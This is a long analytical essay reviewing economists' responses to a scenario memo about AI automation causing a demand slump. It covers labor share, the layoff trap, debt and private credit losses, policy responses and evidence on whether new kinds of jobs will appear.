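Seth Benzell and colleagues describe almost the opposite problem in "Robots Are Us", which Imas summarizes. The economy in their model shrinks because people save too little. Capital and computer code produce one good, "corn", which represents anything machines can make. People provide the other, "prayers", which represents services such as therapy. Everyone works when young and lives on savings when old.

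At first, longer-lasting code makes programmers more valuable, and wages and savings rise. But old code competes with new programmers. Once a chess program beats every human player, for example, nobody needs to pay for a better one. Programmers move into services, wages fall there too, and the young can't save as much. Their savings fund the capital stock, so the next generation has less capital.

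In one simulation, people save 20% and technology improves so that 70% of code survives from one period to the next instead of none. National income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. The capital stock falls by 65% and wages by 25%. When people save 85% instead, the same technology leaves everyone permanently better off.

Each period in this model lasts 30 to 40 years, so it does not support the prediction of a crash by 2028. It also makes the choice of policy harder, because in Imas's model the government should give money to people who will spend it, while in Benzell's it should give money to people who will save it.

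### Why Imas still expects growth

Imas gives four reasons to doubt that output would actually fall.

Imas's first reason is that the labor share would have to fall a long way, while even aggressive forecasts assume a gradual transition. He expects people to keep an advantage in work that requires physical presence or trust, or in which regulation requires a human decision. But in his own example, a fall of three points is enough to shrink the economy if people buy only 5% more. How far the labor share must fall depends on his second reason, that people may always want more. Earlier generations did not imagine air conditioning, cosmetic surgery or video games, and AI could give wealthy owners new things to want, such as treatments that extend life.

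The third reason follows from the second. In the model, firms don't invest the owners' savings because they expect no customers, but a firm that invents something the owners want has customers. This argument is more convincing over ten years than over two, because new industries take time to build. The last reason is political. Imas expects that, before GDP starts to fall, voters will demand more social insurance, shorter working weeks or a share of the profits. In Citrini's scenario, however, politicians are still arguing in June 2028.

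Imas concludes that weak demand could hold growth down, but that a shrinking economy would require near-total automation, no new policies and institutions that never adapt, all at once. He also warns that GDP is the wrong measure of the damage, because if most people lose their main source of income, they can be much worse off even while the economy grows.

### Why firms might automate too much

Imas's model does not explain why companies would keep replacing workers who are also their customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) took up that question in *The AI Layoff Trap*, a week after the memo. They quote the phrase "no natural brake", cite Shah, and ask why sensible firms that can see the danger wouldn't hold back.

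Their answer is that each firm gets all the savings from a layoff but bears only a small part of the lost sales. With their example values, scaled to a wage of $100 a day, AI does a worker's tasks for $30, so the firm saves $70. The dismissed worker replaces 30% of her pay from other sources, so her income falls by $70. She spends half her income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven equal firms share the market, her old employer loses $5 of that and its competitors lose $30.

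Each further task is harder to automate. Suppose integrating the next one costs $1 for every percentage point of tasks already automated. Each firm then stops at 65%, where the next task would cost $65 to integrate and bring in $65 ($70 minus $5). If the seven firms decided together, they would subtract the full $35 instead of $5 and stop at 35%. Automation would then add about $6 a day per job to profits. At 65% it adds less than $2, so the owners lose out as well as the workers.

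Foreseeing this outcome doesn't prevent it, because a firm that keeps its staff still loses sales when competitors dismiss theirs, and it gives up the savings. An agreement to limit automation would break down because every member would gain by cheating. A monopoly would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss of sales. More competition therefore makes the problem worse, which complicates Rajan's hope that competition would spread the gains.

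Fornaro and Wolf identify the same incentive. In the slump they describe, a firm can automate to win customers and still sell less, because all the other firms have automated too.

*The AI Layoff Trap* is the best formal support for the memo's claim that each company's response is rational but the combined result is bad, though it supports less of the rest. Its firms do eventually stop automating because integration gets too expensive, but they stop later than they should. In the basic version, each task also yields the same output whether a person or a machine does it, so weak demand lowers prices and profits while production stays the same. The calculation of losses counts wages and profits but leaves out what buyers gain from the lower prices. Fornaro and Wolf's 2021 paper also identified a possible brake on automation, since a long period of weak demand might lead firms to invest less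 and return some tasks to people.

### A fund that pays everyone

Like Shah, Imas wants a sovereign wealth fund, a national fund that would pay every citizen a dividend. If income moves from wages to capital, people who own some of the capital can keep spending. He cites the Alaska Permanent Fund as a working example. Citizens would not be allowed to sell their stakes, because some would sell in an emergency or fall for a scam and then have neither wages nor dividends.

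The memo contains a similar idea, a "Shared AI Prosperity Act" that would pay households from the returns on AI infrastructure. *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, from the Office of Senator Sanders, lists a more drastic version in which a fund owns half of all AI shares.

To replace the $2.8 trillion a year that workers lose on the memo's numbers, such a fund would have to pay each American about $8,000 a year. If it paid out 4% of its assets each year, it would need $70 trillion, two and a half times annual US output. Imas prefers a fund to taxes on AI companies, which could discourage investment. But he doesn't explain how the government would get the shares. It would have to tax, borrow or confiscate to get that many, whereas Alaska had oil revenue to build its fund.

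A fund would also do little to slow the layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas considered firms that share profits with workers. With the values above, even sharing all profits would reduce automation only from 65% to about 61%, because most of the workers' extra spending would go to competitors. A universal basic income would leave it at 65%. The only measure that brings it down to 35% is a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that competitors lose, or $30 in this example. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that the revenue could pay for retraining. The tax would preserve some wages, while the fund's dividends would support spending after people have lost theirs.

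### Imas on speed in April

Imas sounded more worried in the spring. According to a summary of Odd Lots' *Alex Imas on Why Economists Might Be Getting AI Wrong* (2026), an episode from 18 April, he thought economists might be relying too much on history. If AI spread over several decades, people could retrain and new kinds of work could appear, as happened when farming and manufacturing shrank, but five or six years would not be enough time. He saw no sign that the models' improvement was slowing. This weakens the first reason he gave in January, which relied on a gradual transition. Even so, five or six years is more than twice the memo's timeline.

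He also wanted a "Manhattan project" to measure how much more people buy when prices fall. Suppose AI doubles what each worker can produce and the price drops by half. If customers buy three times as much, the firm needs 50% more workers. If they buy only 20% more, it needs 40% fewer. Software has tended to follow the first case, but economists lack the data to say which other industries do. In his January model, output falls because people buy only 5% more when prices drop by 30%, so that result depends on the same unknown.

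Imas disagreed with Citrini about who would lose their jobs first. He thought truck drivers and warehouse workers were most at risk, because their jobs consist of a few closely related tasks and their employers have a strong incentive to automate all of them. Office jobs usually combine many tasks, so AI can take over some and make the worker more productive at the rest. If he is right, the first layoffs would hit people who spend nearly everything they earn but account for much less of total spending than the professionals in Citrini's memo.

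## Paul Krugman and Noah Smith: debt, financial crisis and government response

In Imas's model, total spending falls because owners save more of their income than workers do. Paul Krugman considered debt as another possible cause. In the week of the selloff, he wrote that AI could cause a recession if the people and companies it hurt were deep in debt, but he saw no evidence that they were.

### Industries that vanished without a recession

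Krugman accepted that AI might destroy whole industries quickly. Video rental stores were everywhere in 2005, and streaming wiped them out within a few years. Investors lost money and some workers lost their careers, but he could not think of a case of such disruption causing a financial crisis. The 1990s technology boom led to a recession only when it ended. A severe recession began in 2007, while the video stores were closing, but mortgage debt caused it.

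Video rental was a small industry, though, and when a store closed, its staff could look for work with employers who were still hiring. In the memo, office workers in most industries lose their jobs at about the same time. Citrini Research also mentions Blockbuster, the largest rental chain, as a company that resisted new technology and died slowly, whereas the threatened companies in the memo use AI to cut staff as fast as they can. Krugman's example is good evidence that the economy can survive the loss of one industry, but weak evidence about what happens when many industries cut jobs together.

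Krugman also wrote that the memo "didn't stress" the replacement of workers and was mainly about middlemen such as DoorDash. This misreads the memo, which opens with unemployment at 10.2%, describes a displacement spiral driven by layoffs, and mentions DoorDash only after job cuts at software companies. The mistake matters because Krugman, like Cowen and Albrecht, argued that lower prices would leave other Americans with more to spend. That argument is stronger for middlemen's lost fees, which customers keep. When workers lose wages, a company's owners may keep the savings instead of lowering prices.

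### How debt could make the losers cut more

Suppose two households earn $100,000 each, and AI moves $30,000 a year from the first to the second. The second spends $20,000 of its gain and saves the rest. The effect on total spending depends on the finances of the household that lost the money.

| Household that loses $30,000 | Its cut in spending | Extra spending by the other household | Change in total spending |
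|---|---|---|---|
| Has savings and no debt | $20,000 | $20,000 | none |
| Has a mortgage and no savings | $30,000 | $20,000 | down $10,000 |
| Same, and its bank wants $10,000 of another loan repaid this year | $40,000 | $20,000 | down $20,000 |

In the last case the household cuts its spending by more than it lost in income. The bank could lend out the extra $10,000 it now has, but that helps only if someone wants to borrow and spend it.

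Eggertsson and Krugman (2012), in *Debt, Deleveraging, and the Liquidity Trap*, built a model around this kind of forced repayment. Half of the households are patient and lend to the other half, who borrow as much as they can. Then lenders suddenly decide that the old limit on debt was unsafe, and the borrowers have to repay the difference. Total spending holds up only if the patient households spend more, and they need a lower interest rate to persuade them. The rate that would do it, *r*, comes from this formula:

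1 + *r* = (income + new debt limit) ÷ (β × (income + old debt limit))

Income here means one household's income, and β, which is slightly below 1, measures how much patient households value spending next year compared with spending now. With an income of 100, a β of 0.96 and a debt limit that stays at 60, the interest rate is 4.2%. If the limit drops to 55, the rate has to fall to 0.9%, which a central bank can arrange. If the limit drops to 50, the rate has to fall to −2.3%. Central banks can't push rates far below zero, so the economy slumps unless people expect enough inflation to make up the difference.

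The blog post *Krugman and Eggertsson on why more spending may make sense* (2011) quotes the paper's claim that in such a slump "increased productivity can reduce output". Cheaper production pushes prices down, which increases the real burden of existing debts, so borrowers have to cut their spending again. Krugman's exception is therefore more important than his short post suggests, because once a debt slump has begun, the falling prices that he expects to support spending could make the slump worse.

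Krugman wrote that there was "no evidence" of such debts, but he gave no figures. The memo describes two groups of heavy borrowers: software companies that investors bought with borrowed money, and professionals with mortgages.

### Mortgages

Most data on household debt support Krugman. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said in May that business and household debt, relative to GDP, had fallen to levels last seen in the early 2000s. Few homeowners were behind on their mortgages. The report valued residential real estate at almost $60 trillion, so the memo's $13 trillion of mortgages equals about 22% of that value. The report found some distress among recent buyers with small down payments and borrowers with government-backed loans. 樊 (2026) summarized the Fed's November edition in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值*, for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Household debt was still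 falling relative to GDP and was below its historical median.

But the memo is about people with credit scores of 780 who put 20% down and whose finances look excellent until they lose their jobs. The Fed takes comfort that people with strong credit histories owe most household debt, and these are the same people. A credit score records how reliably a borrower has paid in the past, which is little help in judging whether AI will take over their job.

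Suppose the memo's product manager, whose pay falls from $180,000 a year to $45,000, has a $500,000 mortgage at 6.5% over 30 years. The payment is about $3,160 a month, or 21% of her old pretax pay and 84% of her new pretax pay. In the memo, people like her keep up their payments by draining their savings and giving up almost everything else. Restaurants and shops therefore lose her business long before her bank loses any money.

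The bank may not lose money even if a borrower has to sell. The largest fall in house prices the memo gives is 11%, in San Francisco. Someone who bought a $1 million home there with 20% down owes at most $800,000 on a house now worth $890,000. After paying 5% in selling costs, she can still repay the loan, though she loses more than three-quarters of her down payment. Prices would have to fall by about 16% before the sale left the bank short. A wave of forced sales might push them down that far, and Citrini presents this as a danger for the second half of 2028. So by the memo's end date, mortgages have deepened the fall in spending but have not yet caused a banking crisis.

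### Loans to software companies

Krugman's claim of "no evidence" is weaker on private credit. In the memo, private-equity firms have bought software companies with large loans, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. Citrini's main example is Zendesk, which makes software for customer service departments. Two private-equity firms bought it in 2022 for $10.2 billion, with a debt package of about $5 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone-Led Group Provides $5 Billion of Debt for Zendesk* (2022) reported that $3.75 billion of this was an ordinary loan and the rest was credit that Zendesk could draw on later. In the memo, AI agents solve customers' problems without Zendesk's system, and Zendesk breaks the terms of its loan, which by September 2027 is worth 58 cents on the dollar.

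Something similar happened more than a year earlier to a real company, Medallia, which sells software that collects and analyzes customer feedback. The private-equity firm Thoma Bravo bought it in October 2021 for around $6.4 billion, according to *Private Credit*, a report by the credit rating agency KBRA. Lenders provided $1.8 billion, less than 30% of the price, which looked safe. By May 2026 the loan had grown to nearly $3 billion. Medallia's interest bill then rose above its annual earnings, and Thoma Bravo gave the company to its lenders. Lenders valued the loan at an average of 61.2 cents on the dollar, according to With Intelligence's *Thoma Bravo hands Medallia to lenders*.

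Citrini had written that fund managers would lower the value of such loans slowly, from 100 cents to 92 and then 85, while similar companies on the stock market had already lost half their value. Medallia's lenders did much the same. One Blackstone fund valued its loan at 87 cents in June 2025, about 82 in September and about 78 in December. Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone Private Debt Fund Sees More Stress in Software Asset* (2026) reported the December value on 25 February, three days after the memo. Blackstone said this value implied that the company had lost over 70% of its original worth. A 70% fall from $6.4 billion leaves about $1.9 billion, enough to cover roughly 65 cents on the dollar of a $3 billion loan, which is well below 78 cents and close to the later average.

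Lenders also disagreed about what Medallia's debt was worth. Octus, a credit research firm, found that funds run by Monroe still valued it at 98.5 cents on the dollar after Blackstone had cut its valuation to about 87. At the end of 2025, two Blackstone funds' valuations differed by eight cents.

Medallia is less clearly a case of AI destroying a business. Blackstone blamed a slower-than-expected turnaround, and KBRA notes that buyers were paying peak prices for software companies around the time of the 2021 deal. But investors had become nervous about the whole category. A loan to Qualtrics, Medallia's closest competitor, fell from full value in February to around 85 cents on the dollar within a few months.

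In July, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, looked for wider damage. Its bulletin *AI disruption in private credit* (2026) examined business development companies (BDCs), funds that lend mostly to smaller firms and sell shares to investors. BDCs had lent about $115 billion to software firms, a fifth of their lending. Uncertainty about AI had not yet affected these loans, and neither the funds nor their shareholders priced them differently from other loans. That could mean the loans are sound, but after the Medallia case, it may also mean that lenders take a long time to admit a problem.

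Defaults did rise in 2026, but mostly outside software. A Wall Street Journal analysis, reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, found that second-quarter default rates at funds run by Ares, Blackstone, Blue Owl and Golub were the highest since at least 2021. Most of the bad loans were to health care companies and businesses hurt by oil prices, such as a dental services firm and a maker of plastic film. Software was the main worry for the future because it made up more than 20% of many portfolios. David Golub, who helps run one of the firms, rejected both the view that "the sky is falling" and the view that nothing was wrong.

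### Whether the losses could spread

Nobody has a firm figure for how much private lenders have at stake in software. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Credit Funds Redemption Restrictions* put their exposure to software sold by subscription at about $500 billion in December 2025. KBRA DLD's *SaaS borrowers account for just 8% of 2025 private credit loans* (2026) counted only software companies owned by private-equity firms, which made up 9% of a $1 trillion set of loans, or about $90 billion. The size of the whole private credit market is also uncertain. Citrini's memo puts it at $2.5 trillion without saying which countries that covers, while EconoTimes' *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says* (2026) gives a Fed estimate of $1.9 trillion for the United States at the end of 2025.

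If the highest estimate of software loans is right, half of them default, and lenders recover 58 cents on the dollar, as with Zendesk in the memo, lenders would lose about $105 billion. US shares were worth $83 trillion at the end of 2025, so a 1% fall like the one on 23 February costs shareholders roughly $800 billion without causing a crisis. Whether a loss causes a crisis depends less on its size than on whether those who bear it have promised the money to others.

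Private credit funds have mostly avoided that problem because investors traditionally commit their money for seven to ten years, as Citrini acknowledges, so they can't all demand it back at once as bank depositors can. But about 20% of the money is now in funds that let individual investors withdraw every quarter, usually up to a total of 5% of the fund, according to *Funding Risks*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's May report. In *BDC Redemption Requests Exceed 10% in Q2*, Wang found that investors asked to withdraw 11.1% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 9.7% in the first, and that exposure to software was the main reason. If a fund receives requests for 11.1% and pays out 5%, someone who asks for $10,000 gets about $4,500 and has to wait for the rest.

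The cap frustrates investors, but it keeps the fund from having to sell loans quickly. The Fed calculated that the ten largest of these funds had enough cash and bank credit for at least three quarters of withdrawals at the 5% level, and it called the risk "limited and manageable". Its remaining concern was that weaker companies would find it harder to borrow. In October, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reported that Fed governor Lisa Cook saw no additional risk to the financial system for now but wanted better information. The Financial Stability Board, an international watchdog, was more worried. It warned that defaults were still only about 1% but rising, in a market that had never been through a real crisis, according to Wealth Professional's *Private credit's retail boom is making regulators nervous*.

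Life insurers are the most dangerous link in the memo's chain because they owe the money they invest to their customers. Apollo, KKR and other investment firms bought insurers and put customers' retirement savings into loans the firms had arranged themselves. Suppose an insurer has $100 of assets and owes its customers $92, leaving $8 of capital to absorb losses. If $5 of the assets are software loans and their value falls to 60 cents on the dollar, the insurer loses $2, a quarter of its capital. In the memo, regulators then decide all such loans are riskier than they had thought and require insurers to hold more capital. The insurer has to raise money or sell assets at a bad time, even though no customer has asked for money back.

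Fed data make this plausible but do not show that it is happening. About 37% of life insurers' assets in 2024 were hard to sell quickly, though software loans are only part of that. In May 2026 the largest insurers' borrowing, relative to their capital, was in the top quarter of its historical range. Banks looked much stronger, with capital near record levels. Krugman's claim therefore holds up well for households and banks, but he did not examine insurers, where the memo's case is strongest.

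### The debts of the AI builders

By late 2026, debt was growing fastest at companies that expected to gain from AI. According to 樊's summary of the Fed's November report, new debt for advanced computing exceeded $680 billion in the year to October, about five times the total for 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of new bonds from financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed thought this investment might soon outpace the telecommunications boom of the 1990s. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that 87% of the people the Fed surveyed named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from half in the spring. Their worries included complicated financing and the chance that disappointing AI profits would bring down share prices.

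A crash that began with AI companies' debts would fit Krugman's remark about the 1990s better than it fits the memo. Their borrowing adds to spending while the boom lasts, which helps make up for lost wages, but it becomes dangerous if profits disappoint and the building stops. In Citrini's scenario, the technology works, the data centers stay busy and the companies building them thrive.

### "We know how to deal with it"

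Noah Smith went further than Krugman by considering what would happen if they were wrong. The subtitle of his Noahpinion post called an economic crash caused by AI unlikely, and added that "we know how to deal with it" if one comes. His complaint that Citrini has no explicit model is also relevant here, because the right response depends on the cause of the crash. If the cause is too little spending, a central bank can cut interest rates and buy bonds, and a government can spend more or send people money.

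Citrini's narrator has already answered that no rate cut or purchase of bad loans would make the product manager worth her old salary again. He is right, and lower rates would not help much with her mortgage either. Cutting her rate from 6.5% to 4% would lower her payment from $3,160 to about $2,390 a month, still 64% of her new pay, and she would struggle to get the new loan on that income. But a neighbor with the same mortgage who still has a job would save about $9,300 a year and could spend it, and most professionals in the memo are in the neighbor's position. The narrator is therefore wrong if he means that rate cuts can't raise total spending.

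Direct payments would reach the product manager herself. Unemployment in the memo rises by about six percentage points, or roughly 10 million people. Paying each of them $50,000 a year would cost about $500 billion, less than 2% of GDP. According to the memo, the government ran deficits of 15% of GDP during the pandemic, so it could afford this for a while. Replacing all the wages lost in the memo would cost about 10% of GDP a year.

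Smith's confidence is easier to justify for the slump than for the lost careers, because the memo's professionals may need payments for much longer. In the passage quoted in the 2011 blog post, Eggertsson and Krugman call the effects of a debt shock "inherently temporary", because borrowers eventually finish paying down what they owe. Government spending can therefore be temporary too. But the professionals may never get their old incomes back, so the government would need a permanent source of money, such as the taxes and funds that Shah and Imas propose.

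Governments also have to act in time. In the memo, the economy starts shrinking around the beginning of 2027, and politicians are still arguing about payments to displaced workers nearly a year and a half later, in June 2028. Congress moved much faster in March 2020, when it passed a package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the declaration of a national emergency. After the recession that began in December 2007, it took 14 months to pass the main stimulus law, but it had already approved tax rebates and a bank rescue by then. The memo's government is therefore slower than the real one was, though not absurdly so.

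Unemployment insurance would start without a new law, but it is poorly suited to these workers. States cap the weekly payment, so it replaces a much smaller share of a $180,000 salary than of an ordinary wage. Most states also stop paying after about six months. The product manager's benefits would run out at about the time she gives up her job search and starts driving for Uber.

One way to avoid the delay is to agree on the response beforehand, as van Geelen wanted. In *Barr*, Campbell (2026) reported in September that Fed governor Michael Barr saw no material effect of AI on the job market yet but thought governments and businesses should prepare anyway. Congress could, for example, pass a law that raises benefits automatically when unemployment rises past a set level. To help in Citrini's scenario, it would have to pass the law by the end of 2026, while share prices are still near their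 peak and unemployment still looks normal.

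## David Autor and others: whether AI will create new kinds of jobs

Several of Citrini's critics expected dismissed professionals to find comparable work, partly in jobs that nobody can name yet. Claudio Irigoyen of Bank of America and his colleague Antonio Gabriel wrote that the economy would create jobs that are "even difficult to foresee at this point". PYMNTS reported their view on 1 March 2026 in *BofA Economists See AI Creating New Types of Jobs*. Irigoyen and Gabriel compared AI with the change in farming, which employed 40% of American workers in the early 1900s and employs about 1% today. In his Chicago Booth column, Rajan gave the internet influencer as an example of a new kind of job.

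Frank Flight of Citadel Securities explained why such jobs should keep appearing. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would bring a 15-hour working week by the 21st century. Productivity did rise, but people kept working because they wanted better goods and services that hadn't existed before. "Keynes underestimated the elasticity of human wants," Flight wrote, in a passage that Lichtenberg quoted. This is a good reason to expect people to keep buying new things, but that demand will create jobs only if those things require human work.

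Timothy Taylor, an economist who writes the Conversable Economist blog, was more cautious on 2 March. He thought AI might make "new and previously unimagined jobs" possible, but he also listed jobs that technology had eliminated. Almost every sizable American village had a blacksmith for much of the 19th century. By 1900, too few remained for the census to count them separately.

### Counting new job titles

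*The End of Work?* (2026), an essay published by the Washington think tank AEI on the same day as the memo, cites the best-known evidence for new jobs. It reports that about 60% of American workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940, and that new occupations account for more than 85% of net job growth since then. AEI got the figures from the bank Goldman Sachs. They are based on research by David Autor, a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller.

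In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) looked for new kinds of work by comparing successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of about 35,000 job titles. People describe their jobs on census forms in their own words, and clerks match each answer to a title in the index. When clerks repeatedly see a title that the index lacks, they tell their managers, who add it if it is distinct and common enough. The researchers ignored changes of wording, so "software applications developer" didn't count as new when "software developer" was already listed.

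The bureau added "airplane designer" in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "wind turbine technician" in 2010. But it also added "sommelier" in 2010, long after restaurants began to employ sommeliers. A new title can mean that an old specialty has become common, so AEI goes too far when it refers to occupations that "didn't exist".

The 60% is also approximate, because the bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if 30 of an occupation's 100 titles were new, 30% of its workers did new work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) later checked this assumption in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, using job descriptions that more than 18 million workers had written in confidential census surveys between 2011 and 2023. They found that 18.3% of workers held jobs with titles introduced since 1970. The older method would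 have given about one in three.

If that method overstated the longer period by the same proportion, the 60% would fall to about 33%, and AEI's 85% of job growth to about 47%. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers think the method exaggerates most for recent job titles, which few people hold at first. New work still matters a great deal for employment, but the data no longer clearly support the claim that most Americans do it.

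### Which inventions lead to new work

The 2024 paper also examined where new job titles come from, and some of its results give less support to Citrini's critics. The researchers used software to compare the text of American patents with descriptions of jobs. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers perform, such as a 1976 mail-processing machine that they linked to mail handlers. They classed it as augmentation, meaning an invention that makes the work more useful or more varied, if it resembled what an occupation produces. One such patent was a 1999 method of repairing fingernails, and "fingernail technician" entered the index in 2000. A patent could belong to both groups.

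New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. To check whether patents caused these changes, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough inventions to predict patents two decades later, and the results held. They also found signs that automation had become more damaging to employment since 1980, while augmentation had not become more helpful. They warn that their measures are too rough to settle this.

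New work doesn't automatically follow when machines take over old work. Irigoyen and Gabriel's prediction holds only if AI makes some workers' output more valuable as well as replacing other workers. It may well do both, since the same occupations tended to attract both kinds of patent in the past.

New work also depends on demand. When Chinese imports cut demand for what some American occupations produced, fewer new job titles appeared in those occupations, even after the researchers accounted for the fall in employment. In a slump like the one in the memo, new specialties would probably emerge more slowly while more people needed them. The prediction of new jobs therefore depends partly on whether Cowen and Albrecht are right that spending would hold up.

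Autor and colleagues tested the opposite case by comparing counties where the US government paid for large factories during the Second World War with counties where it did not. They found no difference in new work between the two groups in 1940. By 1950, the share of workers in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with the factories. That gain was small compared with the share of all workers in new work, about 7%, but 85% to 90% of it was in technical specialties, which tend to pay more.

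Autor thinks governments could use their spending in a similar way now. In MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* (2026), he said that more than half of American health care spending is public. Governments could use that influence to favor AI that lets more kinds of staff do skilled work over AI that only replaces them. He wasn't sure the market would favor the first kind by itself.

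### Who gets the new jobs, and what they pay

In the memo, the jobs that AI creates pay "a fraction of what the old ones did". In the past, new work usually paid more than old work. The average difference in recent years is about 17%, mostly because well-paid occupations produce more new specialties. When Autor and colleagues compared similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, the difference shrank to 1.8%. The premium was larger for recent titles and for those linked to new technology:

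| When the title entered the index | All new work | Linked to new technology | Other new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | +4.8% | +9.6% | +3.1% |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6% | +4.0% | +0.9% |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% | about 0 | −1.3% |

The figures compare pay with that of similar workers whose job titles are older than 1970. They suggest that the premium disappears within about 40 years, as more people learn the skill or demand for it fades. The researchers can't observe the same job title throughout those years, so the newest jobs might just be better ones. They consider that less likely because the pattern is the same for technical and other work. New work might also attract abler people who would have earned more anyway. But people who did new work in 1940 still earned about 1% more in 1950 than similar people who hadn't, which suggests that they had learned something valuable.

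These premiums are far too small to make up for losing a well-paid career. The memo's product manager went from a salary of $180,000 to earning $45,000 from driving, and a 9.6% premium would raise that to only $49,320. To recover her old income, she would need to enter another well-paid occupation, whether or not its title was new.

She would at least have a better chance than most people. New work goes more often to educated people in cities. Workers with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than similar workers who finished only high school. Those aged 55 to 64 are 0.8 points less likely to do it than those under 30. People without degrees have fared worse since 1980. Many of their new specialties have been in low-paid personal and health services, whereas earlier ones were often in factories and offices.

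The larger difficulty is that new kinds of jobs appear slowly. If 18.3% of workers moved into them over roughly 48 years, that is about 600,000 people a year in a workforce of 160 million. In the memo, about 10 million more people are unemployed after 28 months, or over 4 million a year. At the historical rate, new kinds of jobs would absorb about one in seven of them. Most of the others would have to find existing kinds of work, as workers usually do. Of the people who did older kinds of work in 1940 and still had jobs in 1950, 93% were again in older kinds of work. But in the memo, AI is also shrinking many existing occupations.

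### Whether new tasks will need people

Citrini expected the argument that AI will create new jobs and answered it in the memo. The narrator calls it the "most popular and convincing counter-argument" and admits that it had been right for two centuries, but he rejects it because every new job had "required a human to perform it." In the scenario, a programmer who loses her job can't move into managing AI, because AI can already do that. AI does create work for prompt engineers, safety researchers and infrastructure technicians, but it makes dozens of roles obsolete for each new one.

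Albrecht was therefore wrong to write that the memo "doesn't touch" the question of what new jobs will emerge. He even quoted its sentence about dozens of obsolete roles. Citrini gives an answer but offers no evidence for the ratio.

Census records can't settle this disagreement, because a title enters the index only when people do the job. Suppose a new technology creates ten new tasks and machines perform nine of them. The index would gain one title, and a researcher using it would miss the other nine tasks. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that automation may create new tasks for machines and that they can't measure those tasks. They also can't count vanished occupations, because the Census Bureau rarely deletes old titles in case someone uses them again.

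The data are also too old to show what AI has done so far. The latest edition of the index available to the researchers was from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a similar gap in newer research. Studies of AI and jobs begin with occupations that exist today, because only those have employment figures and estimates of how much of the work AI can do. A new occupation could be growing quickly without appearing in these studies.

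People have repeatedly found new things to be expert in, but we can't infer from that whether AI will learn the next specialty before they do. The research on pay makes this question more pressing, because the premium depends on a skill being scarce. "New work gets old," Autor told MIT, but in the past that took decades. If AI mastered a new specialty within two years, a worker might not earn back the cost of her training.

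Autor also has a reason to expect that people will still be needed to work with AI for some time. In a February 2026 report with Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, which Conversable Economist quotes at length, he argued that a machine must be almost flawless to replace an expert but can help one without being perfect. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor make better diagnoses but can't diagnose anyone by itself. The three economists believe that because AI makes mistakes, it will be more useful in most cases as a collaborator than as a replacement. But they worry that companies will prefer to replace staff anyway, partly because the American tax code favors spending on machines over spending on training.

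That argument is convincing for an AI system that often makes mistakes. It becomes weaker as mistakes get rarer, which the memo assumes will happen. Autor himself is uncertain about future new work. "We don't know what it will be," he told MIT, and he added that nobody knows who will be able to do it.

In a 2026 paper, David Autor and colleagues take the worry about machines more seriously than many economists do. In 1891 the British economist David Schloss gave the name "lump of labour" to the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out, and economists have used the phrase ever since to dismiss fears of automation. Autor and colleagues reply that the amount of work can grow without limit while machines become the cheaper way to do more and more of it.

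### When AI is better at everything

Albrecht's argument from comparative advantage is meant to cover even that case, because it doesn't depend on AI doing any task badly. In his example, AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for someone in person.

Suppose a person can produce one unit of code or one unit of care in an hour, and an hour of AI produces 100 units of code or 10 of care. A town has 100 hours of human work and 10 hours of AI, and it needs 100 units of care.

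| Who provides the care | Care | Code |
|---|---|---|
| AI, while people write code | 100 units | 100 units |
| People, while AI writes code | 100 units | 1,000 units |

The town gets 900 more units of code if people provide the care, even though AI is better at it. Each unit of care means 10 fewer units of code when AI provides it, but only one fewer when a person does. Leaving people idle would therefore be wasteful.

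The example also shows how much people could earn. If code sells for $1 a unit, an hour of AI coding brings in $100. The AI's owner will switch it to care only if the 10 units of care it can produce in an hour sell for at least $10 each. A person who charges less than $10 an hour therefore keeps the care job. She won't accept less than the $1 an hour she could earn from coding, so her wage will be between $1 and $10.

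Now suppose AI becomes so plentiful that code sells for 10 cents. An hour of AI is then worth $10, so its owner will provide care for $1 a unit, and a person can charge no more than $1 an hour. An hour's pay still buys her as much code as before, so she is no poorer if AI makes everything she needs. But if AI hasn't also made her rent and food cheaper, she can't live on the wage. An employer couldn't legally pay it either, since the federal minimum wage is $7.25.

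Autor and colleagues mention the same possibility in a footnote on theories in which machines take over ever more tasks. In those theories, pay falls toward the cost of using a machine instead, which "may not be a subsistence wage". They also quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared workers to the farm horses that tractors replaced. A horse would have had a comparative advantage in something even on a farm with a tractor, but farmers stopped keeping horses because that work was worth less than the feed. Albrecht promised to address the horse comparison in a later post.

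This argument depends on AI being scarce. People keep the care work because using AI for care leaves less of it for writing code. If some AI capacity is idle, using it for care doesn't reduce the amount of code written, and its owner can lower the price until it barely covers electricity and equipment. The shortage of computing that Flight predicted would therefore protect wages as well as slow adoption, while the price cuts of 2026 would tend to lower wages.

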